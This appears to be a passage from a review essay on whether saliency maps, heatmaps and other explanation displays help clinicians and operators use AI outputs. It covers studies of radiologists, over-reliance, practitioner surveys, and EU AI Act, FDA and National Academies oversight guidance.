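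Only one of the 30 assessments changed after an explanation, and that explanation was a feature plot. Yet the radiologists said they would be much more willing to use an AI with heatmaps than one without explanations, with a median rating of 5 out of 5. Six of the nine radiologists with usable rankings preferred heatmaps to the other two kinds of explanation. A consultant radiologist had written the recommendations and explanations from real medical reports, so the radiologists were rating mock-ups that did not describe any model.

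The study also reports that the radiologists found all three kinds of explanation significantly useful. But the statistical test compared their ratings with 1, the lowest point on the scale, so no rating could count against the explanations. The test of their willingness to use the AI was fairer because it compared ratings with the midpoint.

### A favourable result from lung scans

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit for lung scans in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, so a typical radiologist's errors fell from about 30 images to one. Reading time fell by about 25%.

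The radiologists had seen every image before they read it with a heatmap. People usually work faster the second time, and they may correct mistakes just by looking again. The paper does not describe a break between the readings or a random order. The images also seem to come from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. Neighbouring slices of the same lungs look very similar, so a radiologist who recognised a tumour in one slice could use that knowledge when reading the others.

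Even if the improvement came from the AI, it may not have come from the heatmap. Nady and colleagues report accuracies of 99.5% and 99.9% for their best networks. If the heatmap gave away the network's answer, a radiologist could have reached almost the same accuracy by copying that answer. To rule this out, the study needed a condition in which radiologists saw the answer without the heatmap, as in the study of neurosurgeons.

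The radiologists also had few chances to accept wrong outputs, because the networks were highly accurate. One network misclassified only 7 of the 912 test images. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about over-reliance. A better experiment would randomise which images each radiologist saw first with a heatmap, leave several weeks between readings, and include enough of the network's mistakes to measure how often radiologists catch them.

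### What the reviews found

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of medical decisions with AI support, 13 of which measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made it worse in two and had no detectable effect in six, though some of those six may have been too small to detect one. These counts cover all kinds of explanation, not just heatmaps, and don't show how large the effects were on average. Still, they make a large and reliable benefit unlikely.

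The results for wrong advice are more worrying. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept it. But in two others, clinicians' trust or understanding fell when an explanation accompanied a wrong answer, as should happen with a useful display.

The review found mixed results on expertise. Experts and non-experts benefited from AI to a similar degree in nine studies, non-experts benefited more in six, and experts benefited more in two. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. In another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. These findings mostly concern AI advice in general, so they do not show how expertise changes the effect of a saliency map.

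Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, which excludes the lung-scan study and the one with 12 radiographers. Most of the 45 studies they included were surveys or simulations, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Only five measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together, so it is hard to tell whether clinicians who trusted an explanation more were also right more often.

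Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, so the lung-scan study would be rated high risk too. They called the evidence "methodologically fragile". Attribution methods such as Grad-CAM often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear.

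Their review finds more promising results for displays of example images and named medical concepts. The experiment on 220 physicians does not fit well with this, since example X-rays led to fewer correct diagnoses than boxes did when the advice was correct. An example can show what a disease typically looks like, but the physician still has to find the matching signs in the patient's X-ray. The value of an example probably depends on how closely it resembles the case and how much time the physician has to compare them.

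Studies of clinicians' trust have had similarly mixed results. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues reviewed ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024). Explanations increased trust in five, had no effect in three and had varying effects in two. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. The review counts Gaube and colleagues' experiment among those with no effect on trust, although the marks used in that experiment made some physicians more accurate.

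### Reasons and uncertainty

An experiment outside medicine suggests that explanations can help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In 2016, Mercado and colleagues had people act as an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

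Each participant used three versions of the display. The simplest showed basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the most detailed also showed the agent's uncertainty. Adding the reasoning helped participants accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. Their response time and workload did not increase.

The task gave people a good way to use the explanation. Suppose the agent recommends a boat because it will arrive first, and the operator knows that the commander wants to avoid the harbour. The agent's stated reason shows that the recommendation does not account for this, so the operator can reject the plan without working out a new one. A heatmap is usually less useful to a radiologist, because it marks a region without giving a reason.

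A radiologist can check a written reason such as "fluid at the base of the right lung" because it is specific. Lay people answering Cohen and colleagues' logic questions benefited from written arguments for much the same reason. But these studies provide little evidence that showing a model's reasoning works better in medicine. The radiologists in Baskerville and colleagues' study found the decision trees close to their own clinical thinking, but none changed an assessment after seeing one.

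An estimate of the AI's uncertainty may be more useful to an operator than a heatmap, because it concerns whether the output is right instead of where the evidence is. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 80% of cases, and an AI marks half of its answers as 95% certain and half as 60% certain. If these figures are accurate, a physician who always follows the AI will be right in 77.5% of cases. One who follows only the more certain answers and decides the other cases alone will be right in 87.5%, if both groups of cases are equally difficult for the physician. A heatmap that looks equally reasonable in both groups would not help the physician decide when to follow the AI.

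Displaying a model's certainty works only if that certainty is reliable. In Rainey and colleagues' 2025 study, the network missed an abnormality in one examination with a stated confidence of 99.3%. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which information about certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI's stated certainty was high, possibly because clinicians followed it too readily. Developers can check stated certainty before displaying it by comparing it with how often the model is right on new cases, but there is no equally simple check for a heatmap.

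### Time pressure

An explanation can help an operator only if the operator has time to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations because they delayed decisions, seemed redundant or were too complicated. Some looked at explanations only to confirm what they already believed. In another study, 41 medical practitioners used decision support for chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify wrong ones. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some decisions took so much effort to understand.

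Heatmaps and boxes have an advantage here because people can take them in at a glance. The four seconds that boxes saved in the experiment with 220 physicians could add up over a long shift. But physicians may have been faster because the boxes led them to check the advice less before accepting it. A display that points to one region may also lead people to skip the rest of the image, which matters if the AI has missed something there.

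None of these experiments varied the time allowed for the same task, so they cannot show how much time pressure changes the effect of a map. The experiment with 220 physicians ran on a website that did not reproduce the time pressure of a hospital, and Rainey and colleagues designed their 2025 survey to take about 15 minutes. Time pressure could make over-reliance worse, because accepting an output is usually quicker than checking it. It could also lead busy experts to ignore the display, as the interviews suggest. To find out which happens, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to a realistic or a generous time limit and record how many right and wrong outputs they accept with and without a map.

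## How practitioners and regulators use these displays

Experimenters usually show people a finished display, but in practice a developer first has to choose a method, set it up and decide whether to believe its results. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 people with experience of this work about a recent project. Nine had used only models simple enough to understand directly, so the main results cover the other 34. Of these, 24 worked at universities and six in companies.

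Attribution methods were by far the most popular kind of explanation. Twenty-four of the 34 people (70.6%) used them, naming 16 different techniques between them. Asked why they had chosen a particular method, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. People could give several answers to this question and to the next, which asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct.

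| Check | People (out of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Did sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 5 |
| Did not check, and were unsure whether they were correct | 3 |

The most common check is to compare the map with expert knowledge. This measures plausibility instead of faithfulness, so a developer may reject a faithful map that reveals a fault.

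Fifteen of the 34 people (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users. Yet 15 said the methods had helped them significantly, and another 11 said moderately. At least seven of these 26 people must also have been among those who had not known how to check an explanation's quality.

A survey this small can show that such problems exist, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, 15 out of 34 could reflect a true share of about 29% to 61%. Six people are too few to represent industry, and the survey was not aimed at operators. The ratings also cover every kind of explanation, not just attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also note that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic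 about explanations they misunderstood.

### Many new methods, few user studies

The same researchers used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers they studied, which came from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method and 56% reported tests of faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. About 18% were primarily about saliency maps or other attributions.

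Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The check covered all the questions together, so it does not show how accurate any single percentage is. The model recorded only what the papers claimed, so the 56% includes both weak and good tests of faithfulness. User studies were more common, at 19% to 20%, in 2025 papers from two other conferences, one on computer vision and one on language. They are also more common in research on human-computer interaction, which the count left out.

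Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what they are for and how to tell whether they work. They want clear definitions, testable claims and evaluation with the intended users to take priority, though work on new methods can continue. Before relying on an automatic metric, researchers should show that better scores go with better human performance on the task in question. Kares and colleagues' study shows why, since most of its metrics did not favour the map that helped people most. Moshkovitz and colleagues also accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output, an exception that could apply to an operator but not to an auditor.

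Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that many existing methods are too flawed to be worth building foundations on. They reply that they want goals and tests for future methods, as well as theorems about current ones. A second objection is that informal methods can give practitioners useful insights now, while foundational work may take years. They reply that better foundations will save effort in the long run. Their own survey gives the second objection some support, since most respondents said the methods had helped, although nobody measured whether they had.

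Critics can also point out that deep learning had working methods before it had a theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress in its improving predictions, and that research on explanations has no equivalent. This reply is good for the field as a whole but less convincing for specific tasks, because researchers can already count how many planted faults auditors find, or how many wrong outputs operators accept, without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

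### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Article 13 requires such a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations or people that use the system, such as hospitals or banks. The provider, who puts the system on the market, must supply instructions that state how accurate it is. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", so a provider can apparently comply without offering a saliency map or a factor display.

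*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's edition, concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Saliency maps and factor displays are interpretation tools, but the article mentions such tools only as an example of what to consider.

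Neither article requires evidence that a display is faithful. A regulator might still infer this requirement, because a map that misrepresents the model is unlikely to help anyone interpret its output correctly. Technical standards could settle the question, but they are behind schedule.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In several of the experiments with lay people and clinicians, displays led people to accept more wrong outputs. A provider who adds a heatmap to help people interpret an output may therefore increase the over-reliance that Article 14 is meant to guard against. The article contains no guidance on resolving this conflict.

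The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there can be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These people check the match itself, so the safeguard does not depend on a faithful display.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. Two groups of systems now have different deadlines:

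- **Stand-alone systems:** The duties apply from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, this group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.
- **Systems in products that already have EU safety rules:** The duties apply from 2 August 2028. This group includes medical devices.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A system on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can also limit the duties for products whose safety laws already give at least equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which.

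### Medical devices and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. Its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which programs that advise clinicians do not count as devices. One of the four legal conditions for this exclusion is that the program must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the program.

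To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and on what data. The program should also give clinicians relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. The FDA considers it helpful if clinicians can see how the program applied its logic to that patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a treatment guideline. A factor display might do this, but the FDA does not ask for one in this condition, or for evidence that a display is faithful. The FDA also says that some developers may need to test usability. Such tests can show whether clinicians understand a display, but not whether the display is faithful.

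Another condition excludes any program that analyses medical images, so a network that reads chest X-rays remains a regulated device however good its heatmaps are. Programs for urgent decisions also do not qualify, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA notes that automation bias, which increases under time pressure, can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem the software did not flag.

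The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 for AI that does count as a device. The agency warns that a model can learn spurious signals, especially when different groups of patients come from different hospitals, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data. It recommends testing on varied data and reporting results separately for subgroups of patients. These tests measure the harm a spurious signal does, even if no one can see the signal on a saliency map.

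The draft also recommends considering how well clinicians and the device perform together. One way to measure this is a reader study, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the device. Such a study is closer to actual use than testing the network alone, but it cannot isolate the effect of a heatmap unless a third group sees the device's answer without the heatmap. The draft also notes that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

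The AI Act's requirements apply only indirectly in European aviation. Under the amended aviation law, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including transparency and human oversight, when it makes new aviation rules for AI systems that serve as safety components. This could eventually lead to rules about displays for pilots or air traffic controllers, but the amendment itself does not require saliency maps, factor displays, or evidence that they are faithful.

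### Displays for now and explanations for later

The FDA's view of urgent decisions resembles a distinction in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on AI for military operators. The report distinguishes display transparency, which gives operators a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explainability, which provides the reasons for an action or recommendation after the fact.

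An uncrewed vehicle, for example, might provide display transparency by showing its operator its current goal, its planned route and its estimated chance of arriving on time. A chart of the factors behind its choice of route would be an explanation. By this definition, most saliency maps and factor displays are explanations, even if they appear at the same time as the output. The boundary is not sharp, however, because the committee also sees value in showing operators in real time which data a system is using.

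When events move quickly, the committee expects operators to base their decisions mainly on the real-time display. Explanations then help mostly by improving the operator's understanding of how the system works, which is useful in later situations. If there is time to study an explanation before deciding, both the display and the explanation can directly inform the decision. A radiologist with ten minutes for a scan could therefore benefit from a saliency map that would not help someone who has to decide within seconds.

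The evidence for real-time information is fairly encouraging. The National Academies cite a review of 15 studies that found significant support for transparency as a remedy for the problems people have when automation leaves them out of the loop. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment with unmanned vehicles, which the National Academies also cite, adding the agent's reasoning to the display increased correct acceptance of its recommendations by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty as well increased correct acceptance by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%, so information about uncertainty helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong. Other studies had mixed results, and some found that information about uncertainty increased workload or did not improve trust.

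The National Academies warn that explanations can lead to over-reliance. Experts also disagree about when operators should receive information about a system. Some want more real-time information about systems that keep learning, because an operator's mental model of such a system soon becomes outdated. Others think that busy operators cannot evaluate a system during a mission and should learn about it in training, briefings and debriefings. The National Academies want research to determine which approach suits each type of operation.

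Using explanations in training or debriefings would give operators enough time to study them, but would make faithfulness more important. An operator who studies misleading maps after a mission may learn the wrong lesson about when the system fails and apply it to many later decisions.
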